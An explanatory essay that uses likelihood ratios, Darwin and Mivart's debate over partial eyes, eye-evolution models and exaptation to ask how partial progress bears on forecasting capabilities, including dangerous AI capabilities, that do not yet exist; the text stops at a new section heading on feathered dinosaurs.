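# What counts as evidence of progress toward a capability that does not yet exist

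## What the question asks and how evidence bears on it

Evidence of progress toward a capability that does not yet exist is any observation that should change an estimate of whether or when the capability will arrive. The capability may be an organ that no animal has evolved, a machine that nobody has built, or something dangerous that no AI model can do yet. Nobody can test it directly, so people can only examine what already exists, such as partial versions, separate parts, neighbouring skills and trends. The difficulty is working out which of these bear on the missing capability, and how strongly.

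With dangerous AI capabilities, the difficulty is practical because safeguards take time to build. Pistillo and Stix (2024) point out in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* that early awareness gives researchers time to evaluate a risk, develop protections and put them in place. A developer who waits for a demonstration will face the danger before the safeguards are ready, so someone has to judge that a capability is near before anyone can demonstrate it.

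The AI company Anthropic made a judgement of this kind in November 2026. Its safety policy has a capability threshold (a level of ability at which the policy requires new safeguards) for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company declared the threshold met because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones. One day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model alone fell short. Zinner sees no contradiction, since the earlier judgement concerned a single model and the later one concerned where the research is going. The policy covers a doubling that the company either observes or expects, as *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains.

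The *target capability* is the ability whose arrival is in question and which no system has yet. A *precursor* is an observable feature that people expect to appear before the target capability and to make its arrival more likely. A *component capability* is an ability that the target capability needs as one of its parts.

Pistillo and Stix give the example of a thief who wants to empty a vault. The thief needs locksmithing, which requires skill with tools and good hand-eye coordination, and these depend on being able to see or feel the vault and hold the tools. All of these are component capabilities, skills without which the burglary cannot happen, but they differ greatly as precursors, or signs that a burglary is coming. Nearly everyone can hold a tool, so that ability is a poor precursor. Buying a vault door of the same make to practise on is a fairly good one, although owning the door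 is not part of the skill.

Suppose the target capability is an AI model that enables untrained people to carry out complex virus work from start to finish. Writing a workable protocol is one component. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an essay from a Washington think tank, describes a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. A separate trial with 153 participants in a real laboratory found that AI had no significant effect on whether they completed the multistage work. That trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Even if its finding still held, the protocol result would be evidence of progress on one component. *Threshold dismissal* is the mistake of inferring that partial forms of a capability are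 irrelevant because the whole capability is absent. The protocol result would still not show that most of the capability had been achieved, since materials, technique and repeated validation all remained.

### Possible, on the path, soon

People who argue about whether a capability is getting closer often conflate three claims: that it is possible, that a particular development is a step toward it, and that it will arrive soon.

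Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which concerns AI systems that could design and develop their own successors, makes all three kinds of claim within a few sentences. Its claim about a path is that the growing share of the company's development work done by AI points to such a system, if the trend goes far enough and there is enough computing power. It adds that the system does not exist yet and is not inevitable, so it claims only that the system is possible. Its claim about timing is that the system could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. A reader who accepts one of these claims may still need evidence for the next.

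Possibility is usually the easiest claim to support. Finding something else that already does the job is enough, as is showing that no known law forbids it. People could tell from birds that heavier-than-air flight was possible, but not whether flapping machines were the way to achieve it or when it would happen. Similarly, human teams already design AI systems, so the task is clearly possible, but that doesn't establish whether today's coding agents will lead to AI that does all of it.

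To assess the path from a present development to the capability, someone has to specify the stages in between, show how each could arise from the one before, and explain what the development contributes to the later ones. Past cases help if they include ones in which a similar early success led to no further progress.

Estimating when a capability will arrive requires knowing which parts are still missing, how fast each is improving, and whether anything might hold them up. A development can be a real step toward a capability that is still decades away. A capability may also arrive soon by a route that nobody was watching, in which case the disputed development was not a step toward it. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers for this kind of estimate. Under its safety chapter, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers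 estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. They may give a range or a probability distribution, but they must state their assumptions and uncertainties.

### Evidence as a likelihood ratio

The strength of an observation as evidence for any of the three claims depends on its *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable the observation is if the claim is true than if it is false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood*, evidence in probabilistic inductive logic influences the probability of a hypothesis only through this ratio.

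Suppose an analyst gives a probability of 0.2 that some target capability arrives within the next two generations of models. The analyst also believes that a certain precursor shows up in 80% of the cases where such a capability arrives in that time, and in 40% of the cases where it does not. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 divided by 0.4, or 2. Out of 100 cases like this one, the expected counts are:

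| | Capability arrives | Capability does not arrive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precursor seen | 16 | 32 | 48 |
| Precursor not seen | 4 | 48 | 52 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

If the analyst sees the precursor, the case is one of the 48 in the top row, and in 16 of those the capability arrives. The probability goes from 0.2 to 0.33. If the analyst looks and does not see it, the case is one of the 52 below, of which 4 end in arrival, and the probability drops to about 0.08. The same calculation is quicker in odds, where

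posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

If the precursor appears, odds of 1 to 4 become 1 to 2. If it does not, the likelihood ratio is 0.2 divided by 0.6, or one third, and the original odds become 1 to 12.

The precursor here is evidence that the capability will arrive, though arrival is still less likely than not after the precursor appears. Dismissing the precursor because the capability does not yet exist assumes, without checking, a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning that the precursor is equally likely to appear whether or not the capability eventually arrives. The opposite error is to infer an 80% chance of success from the fact that the precursor appears in 80% of successes.

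Only the ratio of the two likelihoods matters. A rare sign that appears in 8% of cases where the capability arrives and 4% of cases where it doesn't also has a ratio of 2, so seeing it also raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.33. Not seeing it would lower the probability only to about 0.19, because such a sign is usually absent whether or not the capability arrives.

At the other extreme, a sign that is present whether or not the capability arrives has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the estimate unchanged. The thief's ability to hold a tool is such a sign. If a component is necessary, it is guaranteed to be present when the capability arrives, but people who list the necessary ingredients of a dangerous capability can easily forget to ask how likely each one is to be present when the capability does not arrive.

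A test can also miss a precursor that is present. Suppose the analyst's test detects the precursor only half the time and never reports one that is absent. A positive result then has likelihoods of 0.4 and 0.2, the same ratio as before, so it is equally strong evidence. A negative result has likelihoods of 0.6 and 0.8, and it lowers the probability from 0.2 only to about 0.16, instead of 0.08. Poor tests therefore mostly weaken the reassuring negative results. AI evaluations can have this problem. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) cites a cybersecurity test on which GPT-4 Turbo first exploited 5% of one class of software flaw. With better supporting software, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt.

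Some statisticians, called likelihoodists, would refuse to use numbers like 80% and 40% here, because they accept only objective likelihoods and nobody has a long record of dangerous AI capabilities that did and did not arrive. Rougher estimates are reasonable, but the answer is sensitive to them. If a second analyst thinks the precursor turns up in 70% of non-arrivals rather than 40%, the same sighting raises the probability of arrival from 0.2 to only 0.22. Much of the disagreement over what an AI result means is probably disagreement about how often the precursor turns up when the capability doesn't arrive, even when the argument seems to be about the result.

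### Missed warnings, false alarms and lead time

A warning system can fail in two ways. A *missed warning* occurs when the capability arrives but no sign preceded it, or nobody noticed the sign. A *false alarm* occurs when a warning sign appears but the capability never follows. In the table above, 4 of the 20 arrivals were missed, and 32 of the 80 non-arrivals had false alarms. The false-alarm rate is therefore 40%, but two thirds of all alarms (32 of 48) were false. People often confuse these figures, but the second depends on how common arrivals are.

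*Lead time* is the interval between a warning sign and the arrival of the capability. A sign can be accurate and still give little lead time, as an experiment in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) shows. Howe trained small language models on an artificial language and recorded when each learned to continue a repeated sequence by copying what had followed it before. Thirty models with identical settings learned this between about 5,650 and 7,400 training steps. One precursor, an internal mechanism that attends to the preceding token (a word or piece of a word), almost perfectly predicted the order in which the models learned to copy, with a median notice of 975 steps. A rule based on the model's overall training error predicted the order equally well, but its median notice was 50 steps, by which time the change was already under way.

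Howe also built models that could not acquire the skill, to count false alarms. The precursor never formed in the ten models trained on text without repetition. Howe then designed a second language in which attending to the preceding token was useful in its own right, and the precursor formed in all ten models that could not learn the copying skill. In that setting it was worthless as a sign of the skill, because something else produced it. Requiring early traces of copying behaviour as well as the precursor brought the false alarms back to zero. These are small models and a skill whose mechanism researchers already understood, so the particular figures will not carry over to frontier systems, but the need to look at cases where the capability never appeared surely will.

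Missed warnings are harder to count, but there is reason to think current methods produce them. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), current tests are not sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. Barnett and Thiergart also doubt that precursors will reliably appear before dangerous capabilities. A dangerous capability may follow its precursor before the next test, or the two may appear together if a single improvement produces both. Precursors did come first in Howe's experiments, including in three families of publicly available models, but the experiments covered only one skill and do not show that the same order holds for others.

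The two errors also differ in how much harm they do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends that policy on dangerous capabilities assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, on the ground that being caught unprepared is far worse than building evaluation infrastructure too early. This seems right for evaluation infrastructure but is less obvious for heavier measures. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early can entrench ineffective interventions, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm.

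In a crude model, preparation costs C whether or not the capability arrives, and averts a loss of L if it does. Preparing is then worthwhile when the probability of arrival exceeds C/L. If the loss is four times the cost, the threshold is 0.25, so in the worked example seeing the precursor justifies preparing, because it raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.33. If the loss is twenty times the cost, the threshold is 0.05, so preparation is justified before anyone looks for the precursor, and remains justified if the precursor fails to appear and the probability falls to 0.08. The model assumes that preparation works and can't be postponed. With a long lead time, it may be better to take the cheap steps immediately and delay the expensive ones until more evidence comes in.

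Biologists have faced a similar problem since Darwin, whose theory required eyes and wings to have evolved through stages that were not yet eyes or wings. Critics such as St George Mivart objected that the early stages would have been useless, and to answer them biologists had to work out what makes one form a step toward another. Unlike AI forecasters, biologists know the outcome and can look back at what came before it. But knowing the outcome draws attention to the lineages that ended up with eyes, and estimating how often early stages are false alarms also requires studying lineages that had the same beginnings and went no further. Another difference is that natural selection cannot favour a stage for what it will later become, whereas an AI developer can fund one for that reason and so may keep going when partial progress brings no return.

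## Partial eyes and the objection that half an organ is useless

In 1871 the English zoologist St George Mivart argued in *On the Genesis of Species* that natural selection could not have started the evolution of complex organs, because their earliest stages would have been useless to their owners. He accepted that species had evolved, and that selection could preserve and improve an organ once it was useful.

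The argument has three premises:

1. Selection preserves a variation only if it already benefits the individual that has it.
2. The variations that selection works on are slight, so a complex organ must begin as something very small.
3. The early stages of a complex organ bring no benefit.

If all three hold, selection cannot preserve the early stages, so it cannot build the organ. The first two came from Darwin himself, who had written that his theory would "absolutely break down" if anyone could point to a complex organ that numerous slight modifications could not have formed. Mivart therefore had to establish the third, and he argued for it case by case, using the giraffe's neck, the filtering plates of whales, the eye, the ear and many others.

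Mivart based his argument about the eye on embryos. In a vertebrate embryo, the skin sinks inward to form the lens, while an outgrowth of the brain forms the retina. Mivart wrote of such structures that "until so far developed as to effect the requisite junctions, they are useless." His argument works only if eyes evolved in the order in which embryos now assemble them, which he said most Darwinians believed. Some living eyes need no such junctions. Dan-Eric Nilsson's *The evolution of eyes and visually guided behaviour* (2009) describes the eyespots of box jellyfish larvae, each of which is a single cell with its own dark pigment and beating hair. The cell detects light and responds to it without a brain.

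Mivart also borrowed a calculation from the writer J. J. Murphy. If an improvement to the eye needs ten parts to vary together, and the right variation in each part turns up in one birth in a thousand, the chance of all ten turning up in the same animal is 1 in 10³⁰, which Murphy considered as good as impossible. But if each change is useful without the others, and selection preserves each one when it comes, the ten changes need about a thousand births each, or ten thousand in all, ignoring the time each takes to spread. Mivart took a further objection from an anonymous review of 1867, that a single animal with twice the usual chance of surviving will still probably die young, at odds of about fifty to one. Darwin conceded the point, but it raises the total only to about half a million births, still far fewer than 10³⁰, because the changes are useful one at a time.

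### Which premise the replies deny

In the 1872 edition of the *Origin of Species*, Darwin added a chapter responding to Mivart at length. He argued that the parts of an animal need not change at the same moment, as breeders had shown. Anyone who could trace the history of the greyhound or the racehorse would find first one part and then another slightly improved, although the finished animal looks as if everything had changed together. This answers Murphy's calculation, but it leaves open whether a slightly improved part is any use in an organ that barely works.

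On that point Darwin's main evidence was the range of eyes in living animals, though he admitted in an 1860 letter, quoted by The New York Times (2026), that the eye still gave him "a cold shudder". Some invertebrates have only a spot of pigment that detects light, and others have a cup with no lens. Chapter 6 of the *Origin* mentions starfish in which a clear jelly seems to concentrate light without forming an image. Darwin concluded that eyes exist in many grades, "each grade being useful to its possessor". *Eye Evolution Simulation with a Genetic Algorithm* (Salas Machado, Castellanos and Lahoz-Beltra) quotes the passage in full. If he was right, the third premise is false for the eye.

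Darwin used the same method on whales. Mivart had asked how baleen, the fringe of plates with which some whales strain food from the water, could have begun. Darwin answered by comparing ducks and geese. The common goose has about 27 coarse ridges on each side of its upper beak and uses them only to crop grass. The Egyptian goose also eats mainly grass, but it sifts water a little. The common duck has about 50 ridges and sifts constantly, and the shoveler has 188 fine plates that resemble small baleen. The goose's ridges do a different job from the shoveler's plates, so an early stage may be useful for something other than its later function. Darwin was careful to say that he was not proposing a duck-billed ancestor for whales, only showing that such a series was not incredible. The birds are therefore evidence that a gradual path is possible, but little evidence of which path the whales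 took.

Darwin disputed the assumption that the giraffe's neck must be useful in only one way. An extra inch or two would help in a drought, but a taller animal can also see lions coming and swing its head harder in a fight. He admitted that he had no definite answer to Mivart's follow-up question of why hoofed animals on other continents had not grown long necks too. Useful first steps toward a long neck were presumably available to many of those animals, but most never developed one.

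The American philosopher Chauncey Wright answered Mivart differently. In *Darwinism*, a review of Mivart's book that Darwin arranged to have reprinted in Britain, Wright complained that Mivart expected selection to act "alone". The theory assumes that other causes, many of them unknown, produce the variations, and that selection sorts them. Selection therefore has to explain only why animals with the first light-sensitive cell left more descendants, not why the cell appeared. Wright was denying Mivart's unstated assumption that selection must supply the beginnings of an organ as well as preserve them. His reply deals with a first step, but I would not stretch it very far. If an organ needed a hundred useless steps in a row, some other cause would have to keep producing them in the right direction, and Mivart would have had a case.

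### A graded path from flat patch to lens eye

Darwin cited the eyes of living animals, but these were scattered examples with gaps between them, and he gave no estimate of how long an eye would take to evolve. As late as the 1990s, creationists claimed that selection would need many billions of years to make one. Nilsson and Pelger (1994), in *A pessimistic estimate of the time required for an eye to evolve*, answered with a *graded path*, a series of small changes from a simple start to the target, with each stage specified.

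The path starts with a flat patch of light-sensitive cells between a transparent protective layer above and dark pigment below. Nilsson and Pelger changed the patch's shape, and then also the density of the protein in its lens, in steps of 1%. They counted the steps between eight stages, from the flat patch to a focused lens eye. The last column below gives the equivalent number of generations, using a calculation explained later.

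| Change | Steps of 1% | Running total | Generations so far (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat patch sinks into a shallow pit | 176 | 176 | 35,000 |
| Pit deepens into a half-sphere | 362 | 538 | 107,000 |
| Opening begins to narrow | 270 | 808 | 161,000 |
| Opening narrows further | 225 | 1,033 | 206,000 |
| A weak lens forms in the opening | 192 | 1,225 | 244,000 |
| Lens becomes denser and rounder | 308 | 1,533 | 305,000 |
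| Lens becomes a sphere that focuses on the retina | 296 | 1,829 | 364,000 |

Sinking the cells into a pit helps because the walls shade them, so each cell receives light from a narrower range of directions. Once the pit is about as deep as it is wide, narrowing the opening sharpens the image more than deepening the pit further does. But a narrower opening also admits less light, and eventually the loss of light cancels the gain in sharpness. A lens avoids this trade-off because it can focus light from a wide opening.

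Nilsson and Pelger calculated the finest detail that the eye could resolve at each stage, and found that resolution improved almost evenly over the 1,829 steps. This bears on Mivart's objection because the path has no long stretch without improvement, where selection for sharper vision would have nothing to act on.

To turn steps into time, they used a standard formula for the response of a trait to selection:

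R = h²iVm

Here R is the change in the trait's average from one generation to the next, and m is the average. V is the variation in the population (the standard deviation divided by the average), i is the intensity of selection, and h² is the heritability, the share of the variation that parents pass on. Nilsson and Pelger set h² at 0.5 and both i and V at 0.01, which they considered low. R is then 0.00005m, a change of 0.005% per generation.

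A quantity that grows by 1% in each of 1,829 steps ends up about 80 million times as large (1.01¹⁸²⁹). If it grows by 0.005% per generation, this takes 363,992 generations (the solution of 1.00005ⁿ = 1.01¹⁸²⁹), or about 199 per step. For small animals that breed once a year, the whole sequence takes less than 400,000 years.

The exact figure deserves little weight because it is inversely proportional to three numbers that the researchers chose. If selection were ten times weaker, the estimate would be about 3.6 million generations. That is still short compared with the half-billion years or more that animals have had eyes, so the conclusion that there was enough time is much more reliable than the exact figure. Chang, Abalusi and colleagues built a tool for varying the inputs, described in *Exploring the Tempo of Eye Evolution through a Web Interface Application*, and their preliminary results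 supported the original estimate.

The model's omissions are a bigger concern. It begins with working light-sensitive cells and changes only the optics around them. Chang and colleagues point out that it treats the eye in isolation, without the nerve circuits that vision needs. It also takes as given the evolution of lens proteins and of any behaviour that would make a sharper image useful. Nilsson told The New York Times that the estimate was "not precise in any way at all", and that its purpose was to show that there had been plenty of time. The model gives a path for only one component of vision. If the nerves took ten times as long to evolve as the optics, even a pessimistic estimate for the optics would be too short for vision as a whole.

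The researchers chose a route and calculated how long selection would take to move an eye along it, assuming that selection always favoured more detail. Popular accounts often call this work a simulation, an error Gregory (2008) corrects in *The Evolution of Complex Organs*, since no population of eyes mutated or competed. Salas Machado and colleagues later ran a toy simulation in which 100 eyes, each a grid of nine squares, evolved over 500 generations from a flat layer into a hollow box with a hole. They also raised the awkward question of how much information about the solution researchers have already put into the scoring rule in all such exercises.

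### Improvements that lead to a different eye

Some improvements to the flat patch may lead away from the lens eye, even though a path of constant improvement connects the two. Frozen Evolution's *Evolution does not optimize, but improves* explains that each variant selection establishes must be at least slightly better than the one it replaces. Selection can therefore carry a lineage to a *local optimum*, a form that no small change improves, even though a much better form exists. Nilsson and Pelger's model includes only the path to the lens eye, so it cannot show how often lineages end up on other paths.

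Real eyes evolved along different paths from a simple pit with a few light-sensitive cells. Adding more cells inside the pit leads toward a camera-type eye like ours, while adding more pits leads toward the compound eye of an insect. Nilsson notes that neither change would have seemed much better than the other at first. The difference appeared only after lenses evolved, because the many lenses of a compound eye must each be far smaller than the single lens of a camera-type eye of the same size. According to Gregory, a person would need compound eyes a metre across to see as sharply as we do now.

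By then it was too late for insects to switch to another type of eye. Land observes in *The Evolution of Eyes* that early eye lineages, with very few exceptions, kept whichever combination of basic features they had first adopted. Nilsson had earlier called the compound eye a "basically disastrous design" that evolution has been struggling to improve, a remark quoted in cogsci.nl's *a bit about the evolution of the eye*. Dragonflies nevertheless hunt very well with compound eyes. Still, anyone who had measured the resolution of early insect eyes as it rose over generations would have been wrong to expect insects to end up with eyes like an eagle's.

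Molluscs (the group that includes snails, clams and octopuses) show the same thing on a smaller scale. Textbooks often arrange mollusc eyes in a row from patch to cup to pinhole to lens. Gregory warns that these eyes belong to living species and that the row is not a line of descent. Some molluscs seem to have specialised early in pinhole eyes and others in lens eyes, so the pinhole eye of the nautilus is probably not an unfinished version of a snail's.

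### Gradual structure, stepwise abilities

Nilsson returned to the subject in 2009 to supply what the earlier model had left out, which was a reason for an animal to want a better eye. Selection never acts on resolution directly. It acts on what the animal does with the information, and Nilsson calls each such use a sensory task. He proposes that animals gained four broad kinds of task in order:

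| What the light sense can do | Tasks it makes possible | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Measure overall brightness | Set a body clock, judge depth in water | Light-sensitive pigment |
| Tell roughly where light comes from | Swim toward or away from light, stay upright | Dark pigment on one side of the cell |
| Form a coarse image | Steer around rocks, find a suitable habitat | Several cells facing different ways, with folded membranes |
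| Form a fine image | Detect prey, predators and mates | A lens |

The requirements come largely from the amount of light available. A receptor that sees half of its surroundings, an angle of 180°, receives plenty of light. Narrowing the angle to 25°, as a small cup eye does, reduces that light by a factor of 42. Nilsson calculated that even full daylight would then be too dim unless the cell had folded its light-sensitive membrane into a stack, because one double layer absorbs at most 0.1% of the light that reaches it. Stacking can raise sensitivity by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Even then, the angle can narrow only to about 10°, which is enough for steering around a rock, but spotting a predator in time takes finer vision, which requires a lens.

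The shape of an eye can vary continuously, because many genes affect it and selection can adjust it by tiny amounts. But animals gain new uses for their eyes one at a time, and an animal either can or cannot use its eyes to pursue prey, even if it does so badly at first. A biologist who measured the angle over which each receptor collects light would therefore report gradual progress, while one who tested the same lineage on catching prey would report a long run of failures followed by a new ability. Both reports would be accurate, but the failures would not be evidence that the eye had stayed the same.

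The order of tasks is a reconstruction from living animals and physical calculations, and it assumes that the less demanding tasks came first. Nilsson concedes that the evidence on the detailed history of light-sensitive cells allows "an army of different hypothetical evolutionary scenarios". The last step is harder to explain than the others. Nilsson (2022) acknowledges in *The Evolution of Visual Roles* that reacting properly to another animal requires separating it from the background, working out what it is and having a suitable response ready, and that it is hard to see how any of these would be useful without the rest. This is Mivart's objection applied to brains. Nilsson suggests that the ability to recognise a familiar shelter came first, since it already involves remembering a visual pattern. That seems plausible, but nobody has worked it out in nearly as much detail as the 1994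 model.

In February 2026, Nilsson, Tom Baden and their colleagues proposed a more specific history of our own eyes, in which the ancestors of vertebrates had a single light-sensitive patch on top of the head about 560 million years ago. The New York Times describes how each stage would have been useful: the patch kept time, cups on either side of it then helped a swimming animal stay upright, and the cups later moved to the sides of the head, where they could sense the flow of the surroundings. One outside biologist called the idea compelling but said that it was not yet settled. Chinese and British palaeontologists have found vertebrates from 518 million years ago that seem to have had four eyes, which the proposal had not predicted.

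### Eyes that evolved in a computer

Tiwary, Young and colleagues tested selection on behaviour in *What if eye...?* (December 2025). They evolved simulated animals that began with one eye containing a single light receptor. In each generation, an algorithm proposed new eye designs, and every animal received an untrained neural network that learned to use its eyes by trial and error over up to a million time steps. The algorithm favoured designs whose owners earned the most reward at the end, and sharp vision itself earned no reward. Nilsson is a co-author, so the study is not fully independent of his earlier work.

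One group had to travel quickly through a maze without hitting the walls. After 50 generations, its members typically had seven simple eyes spread around the body, with four receptors each. Another group had to find food among similar-looking poisonous objects, and it evolved two forward-facing eyes with 225 receptors each. The researchers ran each experiment five times with different random starting points. The same beginning led to quite different eyes depending on the task, which fits Nilsson's account. It also illustrates the point about side branches, because the maze animals got better at seeing for 50 generations without being on their way to a camera-type eye.

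In a further experiment, only the optics of the food-finding animals could evolve. At first, only the pupil's size could change. It shrank from wide open to nearly a pinhole, and then performance levelled off because the image was sharp but dark. At generation 30 the researchers made lenses possible. The first lenses had random shapes, and performance fell. By generation 50 they were slightly convex, and later they became proper focusing lenses behind wide pupils. By generation 130 the animals were finding food reliably, whereas those without lenses had mostly bumped into it by chance.

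The pinhole plateau is a local optimum, and the dip after generation 30 is close to what Mivart had in mind, an early stage that is worse than nothing. The search got through the dip, whereas a real animal with a blurry lens might well have lost out to neighbours with decent pinhole eyes. But the dip probably results from the way the researchers introduced lenses, all at once and in random shapes. In nature, as Nilsson suggests, clear cells could already have filled the cup, supporting it or blocking ultraviolet light. A slight increase in their density would then have made a weak lens.

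The results also call for caution because the simulated genes specify the features of the eye directly, unlike real genes, and each animal faces only one task. The reward for finding food also includes a term for changes in the animal's distance from its goal, so animals are rewarded for partial success. Tiwary and colleagues had good practical reasons for including this term, since learning is very slow without it, but it built in some of the usefulness that Mivart denied early stages had. The study is therefore better evidence about which eyes suit which tasks than about whether a partial eye is useful.

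### The same objection about AI

In May 2024 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, objected to calls for urgent work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. He wrote on the social network X that researchers first needed "the beginning of a hint of a design" for a system smarter than a house cat. He compared the calls to demanding in 1925 that people start work immediately on the safety of aircraft that would carry hundreds of passengers across oceans at nearly the speed of sound.

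The remark can be read as two different arguments. One is that engineers can't do much to make a machine safe before they know how it will work. This concerns the value of early safety research, and it may be right even if the machine is close to being built. The other is a threshold dismissal, which holds that the machine must be far off because no such system exists, even in outline.

The second argument is weak because the finished thing is expected to be absent whether or not it will eventually develop. Imagine two lineages at generation 150,000 of Nilsson and Pelger's sequence, one that will evolve a lens eye and one that will never change further. Neither has a lens, because on this path the lens does not begin to form until about generation 206,000. Its absence is certain in both lineages, so the likelihood ratio is 1. For the first 56% of the sequence, observing that there is no lens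 therefore does not help predict whether one will evolve.

The same was true of aircraft in 1925. There were no passenger jets, but that was not evidence about whether they would ever be built, since there would have been none either way. They entered service in 1952. Someone judging the prospects in 1925 would have learned more from studying engines and airframes, or from the fact that John Alcock and Arthur Brown had flown the Atlantic non-stop in 1919. LeCun could fairly reply that 27 years is a long time and that his complaint was about urgency, but he would need evidence about the rate of progress to show that we have that much time.

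Absence does become evidence once the expected feature is overdue. If the first lineage still had no lens at generation 300,000, we would have strong reason to doubt that it was following the model's path at the model's pace. Similarly, one forecaster might give a capability a 30% chance of arriving each year while another gives it 5%. The probability of three years passing without it is 0.34 under the first forecast and 0.86 under the second, a likelihood ratio of 0.4 against the faster forecast. After one month the ratio is about 0.97, which is why a capability's absence today is weak evidence. Pointing out that a predicted date has passed is a legitimate argument, distinct from a threshold dismissal.

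The usefulness of partial forms answers Mivart's objection, but it also makes them weaker evidence that the whole is coming. If a cup eye is useful in itself, animals will have cup eyes whether or not a better eye ever follows. Nilsson reports that about a third of animal phyla (the main divisions of the animal kingdom) include species with eyes that form some sort of image. Vision good enough to recognise objects has fully developed in only three groups, the vertebrates, the arthropods and the cephalopods (octopuses and their relatives). Every phylum with object vision has image-forming eyes, and so do somewhat under a third of the others, so the likelihood ratio is a little over 3. The figure is crude, because phyla are neither independent nor equal in size. It still shows that an image-forming eye is evidence of the capacity for object vision, although most phyla with such eyes never developed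 it. AI products that earn money at every stage are like the cup eye. The money is enough to explain why they exist, so they are weaker evidence of what comes next than a stage that would make sense only as a step toward something else.

LeCun has also made a better sceptical argument than threshold dismissal. In 2023 he described large language models as an off-ramp on the highway to human-level AI. In effect, this likens them to a compound eye, which keeps improving but toward a limit that its basic design imposes. Unlike the remark about the house cat, this is a claim about the path, and evidence can bear on it. A sceptic can name a component that the present approach should be unable to supply, and observers can then check whether it appears. The claim becomes weaker if it does, and stronger if progress on that component stalls while everything around it improves.

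### Steps that do not pay

Nobody disputed Mivart's first premise, that selection keeps only what is useful now, but it fails for engineering. A company can fund a stage for the sake of a later one, even if the stage is worse than what it replaces. It can also change ten parts of a machine in one redesign, so Murphy's odds of 1 in 10³⁰ don't apply. Finally, a company can abandon a design and start again. A camera manufacturer whose design had the limits of a compound eye could switch to a single lens in its next model, which insects could not do.

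A stage of development that brings no return is much weaker evidence against an engineered capability than against an evolved one. Such a stage nearly blocks natural selection, unless the stage has some other use or chance carries a lineage through it. Engineers can get through it if someone funds the work, so the difficulty depends on how much the stage costs, how long it lasts and how patient the funders are, all of which vary greatly. A laboratory that must show revenue every year is in a position more like that of an evolving lineage, because it can't sustain a long stage without a return.

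The same freedom makes intermediate stages harder to interpret. Biologists can usually infer that a partial eye that has persisted for millions of years does something for the animal, but from a developer's partial capability we can safely infer only that someone was willing to pay for it. The funders may have seen a route to the full capability, or they may have been mistaken, and engineers have spent large sums on machines that never led to anything useful. A budget is therefore evidence of what funders expect, and it is evidence about the capability only to the extent that their past expectations have been reliable.

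Parts of AI development are still closer to selection than to planning. Within a training run, an algorithm adjusts a model in small steps to reduce its error on its assigned task, without regard to later capabilities. The model can end up with a method that works well enough and is hard to improve by further small changes, much as the simulated animals settled on pinhole eyes. But the people running the experiment can see the plateau and intervene, as Tiwary and colleagues did when they added lenses at generation 30.

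## Parts first built for another use

Nilsson and Pelger assumed that the proteins of the lens were already available when they traced a path to the lens eye. Animals already had suitable proteins doing other jobs, such as protecting cells from heat. Biologists call a feature an *exaptation* if it arose for another use, or for none, and only later took on its present one. Exaptations, like the cup eye, are awkward evidence for a forecaster because something other than the later capability explains why they exist.

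The palaeontologists Gould and Vrba (1982), in *Exaptation*, coined the word because biologists were using "adaptation" in two senses. Some meant a feature that selection had built for what it does now. Others meant any feature that is useful now, however it arose. Gould and Vrba kept "adaptation" for the first sense and set out the possibilities like this:

| How the feature arose | What happened later | Name of the feature | Name for its present use |
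|---|---|---|---|
| Selection shaped it for its present use | It kept that use | Adaptation | Function |
| Selection shaped it for a different use | It took on a new use | Exaptation | Effect |
| It arose as a by-product, without selection for any use | It took on a use | Exaptation | Effect |

Their example of a useful by-product came from Darwin. The skull bones of a newborn mammal have not yet fused, which helps the head through the birth canal. But young birds and reptiles also have unfused skulls, and they only have to get out of a broken egg. Darwin inferred that the gaps come from the way skulls grow, and that mammals later benefited from them. He looked at animals that have the part but not the later use, as a forecaster would to count false alarms.

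A part's present use is a poor guide to why it evolved. Female spotted hyenas have enlarged genitals that look like a male's, and clan members sniff them when they meet. A leading hyena researcher concluded that the genitals had evolved for this greeting. Gould and Vrba thought they were more likely a by-product of male hormones, which also made the females large and dominant. Measurements published in 1979 had shown as much of these hormones in female spotted hyenas as in males, and much less in the females of two related species, which lack the enlarged genitals. Gould and Vrba admitted that selection for the greeting could instead have raised the hormones, but they complained that hardly anyone had considered the by-product explanation.

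### Why Gould and Vrba rejected "preadaptation"

Biologists already had a word, "preadaptation," for a part that was later put to a new use. Textbooks usually included an apology for it, because it suggests that the part was preparing for its future. Gould and Vrba thought the word was wrong. If an adaptation is a feature that selection shaped for its use, a feather that keeps an animal warm is an adaptation for warmth and cannot also be an early adaptation for flight. Thanukos (2009), in *How the Adaptation Got its Start*, adds that "preadaptation" makes the later use sound inevitable.

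Some biologists made this mistake when they argued that animals carry many repeated stretches of DNA because evolution needs spare material for the future. Gould and Vrba replied that a future benefit cannot cause anything in the present. The copies may have accumulated simply because some stretches of DNA can duplicate themselves, and some copies became useful later.

Gould and Vrba proposed the term "preaptation" for a potential exaptation, a part that has not yet acquired its new use. A forecaster sees only preaptations, and nothing about them distinguishes them from other parts, since almost any feature could acquire some new use. Gould and Vrba also held that exaptations arise at random with respect to their later effects. If so, a part is no more likely to arise in a lineage that will one day use it than in one that won't. Even a necessary part is then weak evidence if it is common,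 like the thief's ability to hold a tool.

### Feathers on dinosaurs that could not fly

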